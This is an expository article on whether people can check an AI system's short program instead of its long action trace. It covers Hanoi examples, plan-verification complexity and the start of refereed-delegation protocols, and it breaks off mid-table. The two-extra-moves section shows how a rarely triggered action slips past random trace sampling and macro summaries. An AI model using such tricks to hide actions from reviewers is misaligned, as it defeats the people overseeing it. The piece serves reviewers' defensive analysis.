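# Whether humans can audit AI-generated programs in place of the action sequences they produce

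## What a reviewer checks when a program stands in for its actions

An AI system that operates a computer, robot or network carries out its task as a series of actions, such as opening a file, turning a joint or sending an order. The full list of actions from one run is the *action sequence*, or trace. The person responsible for the system would like to check this list before the actions are carried out, but for a long task nobody can read it. Often the system can supply a short program that generates the actions, and the person can approve or reject the program instead. Some of these reviewers do not write software. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) observes that AI agents increasingly generate code to carry out actions for users with little or no programming expertise.

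The question of how much a program's text can tell a reader about its actions is much older than AI agents. In *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, Hoare (1969) held that a reader can in principle deduce from the text alone everything that will follow from running the program in a given environment. A year earlier, in *A Case against the GO TO Statement*, Dijkstra had given a psychological reason to prefer the text: people are good at mastering fixed relations and rather bad at picturing processes that unfold in time. Together these claims form the optimistic case for reviewing programs. Most of the trouble with that case comes from Hoare's two conditions, "in principle" and "in a given environment".

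### A million moves from a five-line function

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes, the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack from peg A to peg C, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The Python function below, trimmed from the version reprinted in *Programming Puzzles* (2021), prints a solution.

```python
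def move(n, source, target, spare):
    if n > 0:
        move(n - 1, source, spare, target)
        print(source, "->", target)
        move(n - 1, spare, target, source)

move(20, "A", "C", "B")
```

The function is recursive, meaning that it calls itself. To move n disks, it first moves the n − 1 smaller ones to the spare peg, then prints one action (move the top disk from the source peg to the target peg), and finally moves the smaller disks back on top of the largest. The last line starts the process with 20 disks. Running the program to write out every move is called *unrolling* it.

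A reviewer can work out the length of the unrolled list from the program text. If L(n) is the number of moves for n disks, then L(0) = 0. Each added disk requires solving the smaller problem twice and making one more move, so L(n + 1) = 2L(n) + 1, the recurrence that *A Historical Account of My Early Research Interests* (2020) also gives. Adding 1 to both sides gives L(n + 1) + 1 = 2(L(n) + 1), so L(n) + 1 starts at 1 and doubles with every disk, which makes L(n) = 2ⁿ − 1. Three disks take 7 moves, and 20 disks take 1,048,575. Reading that many at one move a second would take a person about 12 days without sleep.

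The same person can prove in a paragraph, by induction, that every one of those moves is legal and that the stack ends up on peg C. The claim to prove is that if the n smallest disks are all on the source peg, and any larger disks are anywhere in legal order, then `move(n, source, target, spare)` makes only legal moves, leaves those n disks in order on the target peg, and touches no other disk. The person proves this for zero disks, then proves that if it holds for n − 1 disks, it holds for n.

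With n = 0, the function does nothing and the statement holds. For n of 1 or more, the reviewer assumes it holds for n − 1. By that assumption, the first inner call legally moves the n − 1 smallest disks to the spare peg. Disk n is now on top of the source peg and all the smaller disks are on the spare peg, so the printed move to the target peg is legal. The second inner call then moves the n − 1 smallest disks from the spare peg onto disk n, again legally by assumption. The statement therefore holds for every number of disks, including the 64 of the puzzle's legend, whose trace would take 585 billion years to read at the same pace.

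Most of the skill is in choosing what to prove. The clause about larger disks is needed because the inner calls run while larger disks sit on the pegs, and without it the assumption would not apply to those calls. Harder programs need longer clauses. *Bouncing Towers move faster than Hanoi Towers, but still require exponential time* (2016) proves by the same method that a solution to a variant of the puzzle makes only legal moves. The solution has several functions that call one another, and the proof has to include conditions on whether the height of each peg's stack is odd or even when each call begins.

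The program must also stop. It does, because each recursive call lowers n by one and the function does nothing when n is zero. If the condition were `n != 0` instead of `n > 0`, a call with −1 disks would recurse without ever reaching zero.

### Two extra moves

Now suppose someone adds three lines just before the `print`:

```python
        if n == 20:
            print(source, "->", target)
            print(target, "->", source)
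```

The condition holds once, in the outermost call. By then the 19 smaller disks are on peg B, so the largest disk moves from A to C, back to A, and then to C again. The first two of these moves are extra, and they are moves 524,288 and 524,289 of a trace that is now 1,048,577 moves long. Both are legal, and the final position is correct.

An inspector who checks only the final position will find nothing. One who samples 1,000 moves at random from the trace has about a 0.2% chance of drawing either move of the pair, and would need to sample about 307,000 for an even chance. Drawing one may still not reveal the problem, because each move is legal and looks pointless only beside the other. Someone reading the code, by contrast, sees three new lines in a function that used to have five.

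The condition `n == 20` hides the pair of extra moves from sampling. Without it, the extra moves would occur in every call that moves a disk, the trace would triple to 3,145,725 moves, and a reviewer would see the problem in the first few dozen. A rare action is easier to find by reading the code, where an instruction that runs once takes up as much room as one that runs a million times. Dijkstra made a related point about how to describe where a process has got to. A count of the actions so far identifies each moment uniquely, but he thought it "utterly unhelpful" for reasoning about the process. A reader can tell what is going on from "in the outermost call, just before the largest disk moves", but not from "move 524,288".

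Whether the extra pair is a fault depends on the *specification*, the precise statement of what the program must achieve, what it must avoid and what it may assume. The Hanoi task in *Curriculum Guided Massive Multi Agent System Solving For Robust Long Horizon Tasks* (2025) allows any valid sequence of moves, not only the shortest. It forbids picking up a disk and putting it back on the same peg in a single move, but the added lines use two moves, so they pass. *SmartPlay* (2023) uses the same puzzle but includes the minimum number of moves in the goal, so the altered program fails there.

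Researchers in automated planning build this distinction into their definitions. A planning instance consists of a start state, a goal, and a set of actions, each with preconditions (what must be true before it) and effects. *Automaton Plans* (Bäckström, Jonsson and Jonsson, 2014) defines a plan as a sequence of actions in which each action's preconditions hold just before it is applied. A plan solves the instance if the goal holds at the end, so the padded Hanoi sequence is a valid solution. The paper also gives a program for Hanoi much like the one above, with one small automaton per disk. Not every long plan has such a short program, and complexity theory makes this limit exact.

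### Programs that look before they act

The Hanoi function is *open-loop*, meaning it prints the same moves whatever happens on the table. *The Tower of Hanoi and finite automata* (2009) describes some algorithms for the puzzle as ones a player can apply "with eyes closed". For a fixed number of disks, a single trace of an open-loop program contains everything the program will ever do, so a reader who spent 12 days reading it would miss nothing.

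A player can also solve the puzzle by looking at the pegs before each move. With an even number of disks, the player moves the smallest disk one peg along in the order A, B, C, A, then makes the only legal move that does not involve that disk, and repeats these two steps. This rule is a *policy*, meaning that it gives the next action for each situation. From the usual starting position, it produces the same sequence as the recursive function. The results differ if somebody knocks a disk onto another peg halfway through. The recursive program continues with its original list of moves, one of which may now be illegal, while the policy gives a legal move based on the current position. The induction proof does not show that the policy will still finish on peg C, though, because that would require an argument that also covers the disturbed positions.

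Bäckström and colleagues likewise distinguish representations that store one plan from those that store a plan for every state from which the goal can be reached. Their automaton plans can branch on the input received at the start but cannot track the state as it changes. As a result, in their example of a robot that carries keys around a grid, the component that steers the robot needs a separate entry for every pair of starting point and destination.

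A trace records only one of the action sequences that a branching program can produce. A delivery robot's program might make 30 yes-or-no observations on the way, such as whether a door is open or a lift is working. If each answer can alter what follows, the program can produce up to 2³⁰ action sequences, or about 1.07 billion, and a thousand test runs would cover at most about one in a million of them. *Intent Formalization* (2026) makes the general point that tests check a specification on finitely many inputs, and passing them all guarantees nothing about untested inputs.

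The program text has an advantage here that doesn't depend on the length of any single run. Hoare's rule of composition lets a reader prove that the first part of a program always leaves some condition true, prove that the second part works whenever that condition is true, and join the two proofs. If both answers to each of the 30 observations lead to the same condition, and that condition suffices for everything after it, a reviewer can check 60 short arguments instead of a billion traces. Hoare's rule for loops similarly uses a condition that every pass through the loop preserves.

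The reviewer saves work only if such conditions exist and are short. A door that the robot leaves open after observation 3 may matter at observation 27, and then every condition in between has to include the state of the door. A program with many such long-range dependencies can be short and still be too hard for a reviewer to check.

### What the text leaves out

Hoare wrote that one has to know the properties of the elementary operations a program invokes before reasoning about the program. His example was addition. On a toy machine that can hold only the numbers 0 to 3, the same program computing 3 + 1 might halt, give 3, or wrap round to 0, depending on how the engineers chose to treat overflow.

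Zhai, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran into the same difficulty in *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents*, when they had AI agents write 164 small Python functions with machine-checked proofs. An early version of their rules for Python computed the remainder of 7 divided by −3 as 1, where Python gives −2. In another case, a proof relied on a definition of whitespace that covered only 4 of the 29 characters Python treats as whitespace. A reviewer can't spot either problem by looking at a percent sign or a call that splits a sentence into words. In the Hanoi program, the only outside operation is `print`, which seems safe enough. If it were replaced with a call that drives a robot arm, the reviewer would need to know what the arm does when a disk sticks.

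A reviewer can verify much less about a program that calls a neural model. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, also solved the 20-disk puzzle with a short program. At each step, the program's loop gives a language model the current position and asks for the next move, repeating the question until one answer leads every other by three votes. A reviewer can confirm from the code that the loop takes one move at a time and uses the winning answer. The prompt also contains a correct strategy in English. But the code and prompt do not determine which move wins, so a reviewer cannot use induction on them to prove that the moves are legal.

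An estimate takes the place of the proof. If each answer is right with probability p, and the vote requires a lead of k, Meyerson and colleagues calculate the chance of s steps without an error as (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)⁻ˢ. With an error rate of one in a thousand and a lead of three, that chance is about 99.9% for the full million steps. The calculation assumes that errors on repeated questions are independent, which a reader can't check from the program either. The run did finish without an error. The recursive function and the voting loop are both short and produced solutions to the same puzzle, but a reader can derive the moves only from the recursive function.

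The third omission is the state of the world when the program starts. The induction proof assumes that all 20 disks are on peg A. If the smallest disk starts on peg C instead, the same code's second move places a disk on top of a smaller one. Hoare pointed out that a proof also assumes the compiler and the hardware are correct, unless someone proves that too.

### Verification, validation and three separate questions

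*Verification* means establishing that a program meets its specification, and *validation* means establishing that the specification captures what the person wants. *From Natural Language Requirements to Graphical User Interfaces* (2026) quotes the software engineer Barry Boehm's informal version from 1984, in which the question for verification is "are we building the product right?" and the question for validation is "are we building the right product?"

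Zhai and colleagues write the verification task as a formula, and its parts show what needs validation. For every start state s that meets a condition φ, and every end state t in which the program finishes after starting from s, a second condition ψ must hold between s and t. The specification's writer can make φ too narrow. Their example is a loop that adds up numbers, with a proof that covers only the input zero. The Hanoi equivalent is a specification that assumes n = 0, which a function with an empty body satisfies.

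The formula also does not constrain what happens between s and t. A machine that lifts all 20 disks at once and sets them down on peg C meets any condition that mentions only the start and the end. To rule it out, the writer has to attach conditions to intermediate points, which Hoare's method allows, or to each action, as planners do with preconditions.

The condition ψ can also be too weak. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sorting program whose specification requires the output to be in increasing order. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list satisfies it, because the specification doesn't require the output to contain the same items as the input. In another example, the request is to remove the front element of an array, but the specification describes removing the last one, and a correct proof exists for that too. The paper's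 test set includes 182 pairs of an English request and a specification that do not match, all in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and the verifier accepts every one. The set's designers chose the pairs to have this property, so they show that a passing proof does not reveal such mismatches, but not how often the mismatches occur in practice.

A program can meet its specification and still be wrong, whether or not an AI wrote it. The textbook chapter *Axiomatic Semantics* gives the example of a program meant to return the smaller of two non-negative integers, m and n. The specification requires a result that is at most m, at most n and at least 0, so a program that always returns 0 satisfies it. Requiring the result to equal m or n would fix the specification, but someone has to notice the gap first.

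Watching a run is sometimes the quickest way to notice that a program does something unwanted. In an essay published by O'Reilly, a programmer describes asking Qwen3-30B, a language model small enough to run on his laptop, for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi and then for an animation of it. The moves were right, but the animation showed the towers upside down, with large disks on small ones, and the rule about sizes was reversed to match. He saw this only when he watched the disks move. A proof that the program obeyed its own reversed rule would have succeeded easily. A short trace from a small example is therefore useful even to a reviewer who relies on the program for everything else, because people often recognise an unwanted result more easily than an incomplete specification.

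The Hanoi cases separate three questions that people easily run together when they say a program is "correct":

- Does the program reach its stated goal? A program that prints nothing breaks no rule of the puzzle and leaves the stack on peg A.
- Does it avoid forbidden actions on the way? The machine that lifts the whole stack at once ends in the right position and breaks the rule that disks move singly.
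- Are the stated goal and prohibitions what the person wants? The recursive function passes on both of the other counts and is still the wrong program for somebody who needed the stack on peg B.

A proof from the program's text can settle whether the program reaches the goal and keeps to the prohibitions, given a specification and the behaviour of whatever the program calls. Checking whether it does what the person wanted takes other evidence, because the text doesn't record that. Hoare called accomplishing the user's intentions the most important property of a program, and he offered his method for the case where those intentions "can be described rigorously". *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* predicts that users will often leave part of their intent out of the description they write, in which case a specification drawn from it will allow programs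 they would have refused.

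## What complexity theory says about short programs for long plans

A five-line function generates the million moves of the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, and a person can prove it correct in a paragraph. But the plan for an AI system's task may have no short program, or it may have one that nobody can check. Researchers in automated planning have worked out when each happens, mostly using STRIPS, the standard simple notation for planning instances.

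In STRIPS, a state is a list of facts, each true or false, and the preconditions and effects of actions refer to these facts. With n facts there are 2ⁿ possible states, so a page of text can define more states than anyone could list, and the shortest plan that reaches the goal can be exponentially long. A description of a plan is *compact* if its length is at most polynomial in the length of the problem instance. This means it grows no faster than some fixed power of that length, such as its square or cube, even when the plan itself grows exponentially.

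### Most long plans have no short program

*Algorithms and Limits for Compact Plan Representations* (Bäckström and Jonsson, 2012) uses a binary counter to study which long plans have compact descriptions. The n facts are the binary digits of a number that starts at 0. Action aᵢ is possible when digit i is 0 and every lower digit is 1. It sets digit i to 1 and the lower digits to 0, which adds one to the number. Only one action is possible at each step, so the plan must run a₁, a₂, a₁, a₃, a₁, a₂, a₁, a₄ and so on. The disks in the Hanoi solution move in the same order. The plan's length is exponential in n, but a short program can generate it.

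Bäckström and Jonsson add one more fact, y, and split every action into two versions. Both advance the counter, but one makes y false and the other makes it true. No precondition involves y, so either version works at every step. Counting from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1 takes 2ⁿ − 1 steps with two options at each, which gives 2^(2ⁿ − 1) different plans. They all have the same length, so they are all optimal. With n = 2 there are 3 steps and 8 plans. With n = 20 the instance has only 21 facts and 40 actions, but each plan has 1,048,575 steps, as many as the Hanoi solution for 20 disks. The number of plans has more than 315,000 digits.

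Giving each of these plans its own label requires labels of 2ⁿ − 1 bits, because m bits can distinguish at most 2ᵐ plans. That is one bit per step, so the label is no shorter than a list of the choices. In any language, therefore, some of these plans have no compact description.

In fact almost none of them has one. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs the string without any input. A string of a million zeros has a low complexity, since a one-line loop prints it. Most strings have a complexity close to their own length, and the reason is plain counting: there are fewer than 2^(L + 1) programs of L bits or less, and each outputs at most one string. If p(n) is any polynomial limit on the length of a program, the share of the counter's plans that have a program within the limit is at most

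2^(p(n) + 1) / 2^(2ⁿ − 1),

which tends to zero as n grows, because 2ⁿ outruns every polynomial. For n = 20, even a limit of a million bits, only 5% below the full list of choices, admits fewer than one plan in 2^48,574.

Nothing depends on y in this example, but Bäckström and Jonsson point out that the counter could be part of a larger instance in which y matters. Suppose a trading system either places an order or holds back at each of a million steps. If its choices follow a rule, a program can express the rule. If they follow market prices that have no pattern, a full description of the action sequence is about as long as the sequence. A short program can then produce the sequence only by reading the prices from somewhere else, so a reviewer who reads the program can't see most of what determines the actions.

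### Getting the actions out of a short program

But an agent doesn't pick its plan at random. In the counter, it could make y false every time, and the program for that plan is hardly longer than the plain counter's. A fairer question is whether every solvable instance has at least one plan with a compact description.

Every solvable planning task has a short program that produces a plan, because, as Bäckström and colleagues remark in *Automaton Plans*, the instance together with an algorithm for solving it already represents a solution. An agent could submit the program "find the shortest plan for this task and carry it out". This program is short and settles every action, but a reviewer would have to do the planning to learn what the actions are.

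Bäckström and Jonsson therefore add a condition on how quickly one can read the actions from the description. With *sequential access*, a program outputs the actions in order, taking at most polynomial time for each. With *random access*, a program takes a position i and returns the action at that position in polynomial time, without producing the earlier ones. The Hanoi plan allows both. The number of the disk that moves at move i is one more than the number of times 2 divides i, so disk 20 moves at move 524,288, which is 2¹⁹. A reviewer needs random access for spot checks. Random access also provides sequential access, since one can ask for position 1, then position 2, and so on.

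The results on access use standard terms from complexity theory. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class in which every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. The usual example is 3SAT. Its input is a logical formula made of clauses such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₅", and the problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. A satisfying assignment is the certificate. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A problem is *hard* for a class if it is at least as difficult as every problem in the class, and *complete* if it also belongs to the class. Deciding whether a STRIPS instance has a plan is PSPACE-complete.

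The *polynomial hierarchy* is a series of classes between NP and PSPACE, for questions that alternate "for every" and "there is" a fixed number of times. The hierarchy collapses if, from some level on, further alternations add no difficulty. Nobody has proved that it doesn't collapse, or even that P and NP differ, but most computer scientists believe both, so readers can take "unless the hierarchy collapses" to mean "almost certainly not".

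Bäckström and Jonsson prove that if one algorithm could give fast access of either kind to a plan for every solvable instance, P would equal NP. Their proof turns any 3SAT formula into an instance that always has a plan. The plan's first action commits to one of two answers, "satisfiable" or "unsatisfiable". After "satisfiable", the remaining actions set the variables and check the clauses one by one, and they reach the goal only if every clause holds. After "unsatisfiable", they go through all 2ⁿ assignments and show a false clause for each. The wrong commitment leads to a dead end. An algorithm with fast access would produce the first action in polynomial time, and that action alone is enough to tell whether the formula is satisfiable. Bäckström and Jonsson compare the planner to a theorem prover that outputs the theorem first and its proof afterwards.

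Bäckström and Jonsson prove a limit on random-access programs that holds even if each instance can have its own program, however hard to find. If a single polynomial bounded the size and access time of such a program for at least one plan of every solvable instance, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse. The proof uses an instance whose only plan goes through every 3SAT formula with n variables, tries every assignment on each, and records whether the formula is satisfiable at a position that can be calculated in advance. With ten variables there are already at least 2^960 formulas. A random-access program within the polynomial bound would be a compact way to look up the answer for any of them, and Karp and Lipton proved in 1980 that this is possible only if the hierarchy collapses.

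Yet the same plan has a very short program with sequential access. Only one action is possible in each state, so "do the only possible action" generates the whole sequence. A reviewer could follow the run step by step but would have no quick way to look ahead, so they couldn't spot-check the later part of the trace. Bäckström and Jonsson left open whether every solvable instance has some plan with a compact sequential-access program.

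*Macros, Reactive Plans and Compact Representations*, by Bäckström, Jonsson and Jonsson, draws on a family of planning problems in which every solvable start state has a plan of at most 8n³ + 2n actions, which is short enough to list. Unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, no compact policy that runs in polynomial time covers all of those start states. A reviewer may therefore be able to read the plan for any one start state but have no policy of readable length that covers them all.

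### Checking a macro plan

To verify a compact plan supplied by the AI system, the reviewer has to establish that every action's preconditions hold when that action is executed, and that the goal holds at the end. This covers the stated goal and any prohibitions written into the preconditions. The complexity of verification depends on how much freedom the form of the plan gives its writer. The table gives the worst-case complexity relative to the combined length of the instance and the plan's description.

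| Form of the plan | What it may contain | Worst-case cost of verification |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit sequence | Single actions | One pass through the list, which may be exponentially long |
| Macro plan | Named subsequences, which may contain other named subsequences | Polynomial time |
| Automaton plan | Subroutines that take arguments and branch on them | Complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy |
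| Hierarchical task network with a unique plan | Subroutines that also test the current state | PSPACE-hard |
| General sequential-access program | Any code that produces each next action in polynomial time | PSPACE-hard |
| Unrestricted program | Any code | No algorithm works for every program |

Macro plans are the most favourable case. A macro has no parameters and no branches, and it may not contain itself, even by way of other macros. For the Tower of Hanoi, write M(n, A, C) for the macro that moves the n smallest disks from peg A to peg C. There are six ordered pairs of pegs, and each needs its own macro for each number of disks, so 20 disks need at most 120 macros. Each has at most three steps:

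M(n, A, C) = M(n − 1, A, B), then disk n from A to C, then M(n − 1, B, C)

Only 57 of the 120 occur in the plan from A to C, and they have 165 steps between them.

Bäckström and colleagues verify such a plan by working out a summary for each macro: what must hold before it, and what it changes. They build the summary one step at a time. If ω is the sequence so far and a is the next step, then

- pre(ω; a) = pre(ω) ∪ (pre(a) − eff(ω))
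- eff(ω; a) = eff(ω), overwritten by eff(a) wherever the two differ

The new precondition is the old one plus whatever a requires that ω doesn't already provide. If ω leaves a fact in the opposite state from the one a requires, the macro is faulty and the check fails.

Take two disks. The larger can move from A to C only if it is on A and the smaller one is out of the way on B. The summary of M(2, A, C) grows like this:

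| Step | Needed before the macro begins | Positions after the step |
|---|---|---|
| M(1, A, B) | Disk 1 on A | Disk 1 on B |
| Disk 2 from A to C | Disks 1 and 2 on A | Disk 1 on B, disk 2 on C |
| M(1, B, C) | Disks 1 and 2 on A | Disks 1 and 2 on C |

The second step needs disk 1 on B, where the first step put it, so this adds nothing to the macro's own precondition. The three-disk macros are summarized from the two-disk summaries in the same way, and so on up to M(20, A, C), which needs all 20 disks on A and leaves all 20 on C. The final step is to compare this summary with the start state and the goal. The verification takes 165 small compositions, each tracking at most 20 disk positions, instead of checking 1,048,575 moves.

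The calculation follows the induction proof one disk count at a time. The proof requires a person to think of the right statement to prove, but in the calculation the composition rule produces a statement for every macro. The 57 macros cover only 20 disks, whereas the proof covers any number.

A planner can also write plans in this form from the start. *The Role of Macros in Tractable Planning* (Jonsson, 2009) describes a planner that stores the solution of each subproblem as a macro with an explicit precondition and postcondition, so it never has to generate the same subsequence twice. For several classes of planning instances, it finds an exponentially long plan in polynomial time. Jonsson notes that in the Tower of Hanoi, the planner can reuse the macros for n − 1 disks in the problem for n disks, so it only has to plan for the largest disk.

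However, summaries lose information. In the altered Hanoi program, the largest disk moves from A to C, back to A, and to C again. In a macro plan, the two extra moves would be in the definition of M(20, A, C). These moves cancel out, so the macro has the same summary as before and passes verification.

To catch the extra pair, a reviewer has to ask about the actions themselves. In *From Macro Plans to Automata Plans*, Bäckström, Jonsson and Jonsson study the general problem of deciding whether a given action occurs anywhere between positions i and j of a plan. For macro plans, a computer can answer in polynomial time. It works out the length of every macro from the bottom up, finds the macros that cover the stretch between i and j, and looks for the action in their definitions. To learn whether disk 20 ever moves from C to A, it has to search 57 short definitions. This test would immediately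 expose the altered program, but only if someone thought to ask about that move.

### Subroutines that take arguments

The 57 Hanoi macros differ mainly in the names of the pegs. An automaton plan removes this repetition. Each automaton reads an input string, may branch on it, and outputs actions and calls to other automata. It can pass parts of its input to the automata it calls, but the calls cannot form a cycle. With the pegs as arguments, 20 automata replace the 57 macros.

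This ordinary convenience makes verification much harder. Bäckström and colleagues prove that the problem becomes complete for Π₂ᵖ, the class at the second level of the hierarchy that contains questions of the form "for every x, is there a y such that…?", where a computer can check the rest in polynomial time. Verification has this form because a plan fails if one action destroys a fact, a later action needs it, and nothing in between restores it. So the plan is valid if, for every such pair of actions, a third action between them restores the fact (with similar conditions for the start state and the goal). Both the pair and the repair may lie anywhere in an exponentially long sequence. Bäckström and colleagues also show that the same bound holds for random-access programs in general.

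Composing summaries no longer solves the problem for automaton plans, because an automaton behaves differently for each input string and can receive exponentially many strings in one run. Bäckström and colleagues give this as the intuitive reason it is hard even to tell whether some action occurs in a given stretch of an automaton plan. They state that this problem is NP-hard but do not give the proof. A reviewer with a list of forbidden actions would therefore lose the quick search that macro plans allow.

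The hardness proof in *Automaton Plans* uses a plan that resembles ordinary counting code, with three nested loops. The outer loop runs through every assignment to one group of variables, the middle loop runs through every assignment to a second group, and the inner loop tests the clauses of a formula. The outer counter can advance only if the formula was true for at least one assignment in the middle loop. With 20 variables in each group and 100 clauses, the plan consists of 242 small automata.

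The plan is valid if and only if each of the million or so outer assignments has a matching inner one. If even one lacks a match, the plan fails, possibly after trillions of legal actions, either by calling for an action whose preconditions don't hold or by ending without reaching the goal. A reader could understand each of the 242 automata and still not know whether the plan is valid.

### Programs that consult the current state

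Unlike an automaton plan, a *hierarchical task network* can check the current state as it runs. It uses methods to break tasks into subtasks, and each method has preconditions that refer to that state. Bäckström and colleagues consider networks in which at most one method ever applies and the subtasks have a fixed order, so each network represents a single plan. They show that these networks can express every automaton plan compactly, and that verifying them is PSPACE-hard.

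The same paper has an even simpler example, which in Python would look roughly like this:

```python
state = start
while not goal_holds(state):
    possible = [a for a in actions if a.applies(state)]
    state = possible[0].result(state)
```

The program carries out the first possible action in a numbered list and repeats this until the goal holds. Anyone who reads code can see what it does, but deciding whether it ever reaches the goal is PSPACE-hard. A 1994 construction by Bylander turns any computation with limited memory into a STRIPS instance where at most one action is ever possible. On such an instance, the loop steps through the computation and reaches the goal only if the computation accepts its input. All the difficulty is in the list `actions`, and the program's four lines are the same whatever that list contains. Bäckström and colleagues conjecture that compact plans which keep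 track of the state are hard to verify in general.

Even the last action of a plan can be hard to find. In a macro plan or an automaton plan, one finds it by taking the last step, then the last step of that step, and so on. In the Hanoi plan, this takes 20 lookups and shows that disk 1 moves from B to C. For general sequential-access programs, Bäckström and colleagues prove that finding the last action is PSPACE-hard. They construct programs that always finish with an action named `yes` or `no`, and which one it is depends on the outcome of a long computation.

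Bäckström and Jonsson give a more general reason to expect verification to be this hard. Suppose every solvable instance had a plan with a compact sequential-access program. One could then decide whether an instance has a plan by guessing a short program and verifying it. That decision is PSPACE-complete, so this procedure could solve every problem in PSPACE. If verification were in the polynomial hierarchy, the hierarchy would collapse. So if such programs always exist and the hierarchy does not collapse, checking somebody else's program may be as hard as solving the task from scratch.

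The theorem applies only when someone has to check the program, which is unnecessary if the way it was produced guarantees that it is correct. Bäckström and Jonsson show that this exception covers some hard cases. If only one action is possible at each step, the program "do the only possible action" is correct whenever a plan exists, and the plan it produces is optimal.

This leaves much of the reviewer's problem unsolved, because somebody still has to know that the instance has a plan, and determining that is also PSPACE-complete in general. For the instances built from 3SAT formulas, a correct program needs only n + 1 extra bits, one for the answer and n for a satisfying assignment if there is one. A reviewer can quickly check an answer of "satisfiable" by testing the assignment, but an answer of "unsatisfiable" comes with no assignment to test, so the reviewer has to trust whoever set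 the bit.

A program that is correct in this sense can still produce very bad plans. Bäckström and Jonsson show this for reversible instances, in which every action has another that undoes it, as in the Tower of Hanoi. One process in their program searches for the best next action, which may take exponentially long. Meanwhile, a second process outputs pairs of actions that cancel each other, so the program always delivers its next action on time. When the search finishes, the program outputs the action it found and starts the next search. In the Tower of Hanoi, the smallest disk could move to another peg and back repeatedly during each search.

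This program is compact, every action it takes is legal, and it reaches the goal of every solvable reversible instance. Bäckström and Jonsson call it "to some extent a nonsense algorithm" and note that a random walk would also reach the goal eventually. They use it to show that a compact description with fast access does not guarantee a good plan. If each action costs money or wears out a motor, the reviewer needs the specification to limit the number of actions.

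### When the program can be anything

The programs discussed so far had to produce each action within a time limit. If the AI system may submit any program in a general-purpose language, Rice's theorem applies. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether what it computes has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. For example, no algorithm can determine for every program whether it ever prints anything, although it is easy to check whether the program's text contains the word `print`.

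A two-line program shows why this is so for the Tower of Hanoi:

```python
run(Q)
move(20, "A", "C", "B")
```

Here `run` executes another program, Q, and discards its output, and `move` is the recursive Hanoi function. The two lines solve the puzzle if Q eventually stops and print no moves if it doesn't. An algorithm that could tell for every program whether it solves the puzzle could therefore tell for every Q whether it stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such algorithm exists. If the second line is replaced with a forbidden action, the same argument shows that no algorithm can tell for every program whether it will take that action.

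Rice's theorem rules out only a checker that gives the right answer for every program. A checker can still return "don't know" for some programs, and a cautious reviewer can reject those. This reviewer will turn away some good programs but never has to approve one without proof. Real computers also have finite memory, which makes the question decidable in principle, but the PSPACE results suggest that deciding it may still be impractical.

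A program can also look harder to check than it is. The Hanoi function calls itself, and Bäckström and colleagues warn that their results on automaton plans no longer hold if automata can call themselves. But when the number of disks is fixed at 20, a reviewer can rewrite the function as 57 macros and verify the result in polynomial time. Reviewers could avoid doing this translation themselves by requiring the AI system to submit its plan in a restricted form.

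### From worst cases to human reviewers

The hardness results all concern the worst case, and their proofs use instances built to encode logic puzzles. Everyday tasks can be far easier. *Automaton Plans* includes an example of an automaton that moves a package by truck within a city. If the truck isn't where the package is, it drives there. Then it loads the package, drives to the destination and unloads. A reader can verify in a minute that this works for every truck and package, although automaton plans in general are hard to verify.

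A reader can misjudge even this routine. In an earlier version published by Bäckström and colleagues, the automaton gave the first drive command without testing where the truck was. As they point out, that version is correct only if driving from a place to itself does no harm. The two versions look equally long to a casual reader, and whether the earlier one is correct depends on how the drive action is defined.

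The favourable results don't carry over directly to people either. A polynomial-time calculation can involve 10,000 macros with hundreds of facts in each summary, which a computer can handle quickly but a person can't work through by hand. Bäckström and colleagues write that the simple structure of a macro plan makes it easy to use and understand. That is a reasonable opinion, but they didn't test it on readers. They also describe the line between polynomial and longer descriptions as only a first, coarse classification.

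People may want an explanation of a plan more than a proof, and the outlook for explanations is somewhat better. Bäckström and Jonsson suggest grouping actions that serve the same purpose. In their plan for an unsatisfiable formula, almost the whole sequence alternates between actions that advance a counter and actions that exhibit a false clause. The individual actions vary in a complicated way, but they can be replaced with two labels, and the plan can then be written as a loop that shows a false clause for each assignment. An engineer who could do nothing with the full trace can see from this loop how the plan works. But it is still as hard as before to determine whether every assignment has a false clause, so a reviewer can understand the program and be unable to tell whether it is right.

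A reviewer could accept only programs in a form that is easy to check. Bäckström and colleagues show that, unless NP equals PSPACE, any form of plan that a computer can verify in polynomial time leaves some solvable instances without a compact plan. If every solvable instance had a compact plan in that form, planning would be in NP, because a solver could guess the plan and then verify it. Planning in general is PSPACE-complete, so NP would then equal PSPACE. A reviewer who insists on macro plans can check them quickly but has to refuse some tasks that the AI system could have carried out.

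No language design can avoid this, because the argument doesn't depend on the language's form. Attaching a proof to a less restricted program doesn't avoid it either, because the program and proof together are another form of plan that a computer can verify quickly. For some instances, the proof would therefore have to be far longer than the task description. The argument assumes that the reviewer receives a fixed text and cannot ask its author questions.

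## Protocols for checking a long execution without reading all of it

A reviewer who can ask questions and have two AI systems dispute each other's answers may be able to settle a claim about a million actions by checking a single action. The methods come from research on rented computers, where a client with a weak machine pays for a long computation and wants to verify the answer without repeating the work.

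### Twenty questions and one move

In *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers*, Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011) describe *refereed delegation*, in which a client sends the same computation to several servers. The client is sure to learn the correct result if at least one server is honest, even without knowing which one. The method is easiest to follow with two parties.

Suppose Alice and Bob both run the recursive Hanoi program with 20 disks. Alice honestly reports that the stack ends on peg C, and Bob reports that it ends on peg B. They agree on the starting position, so at some move their records must part. The judge looks for it by asking both for the state halfway through. If the two states match, the records part somewhere in the second half, and if they differ, somewhere in the first. The judge then halves that stretch, and so on. If Bob's record goes wrong at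 move 700,000, the search runs like this:

| Round | State requested | Answers | Moves still in question |
|---|---|---|---|
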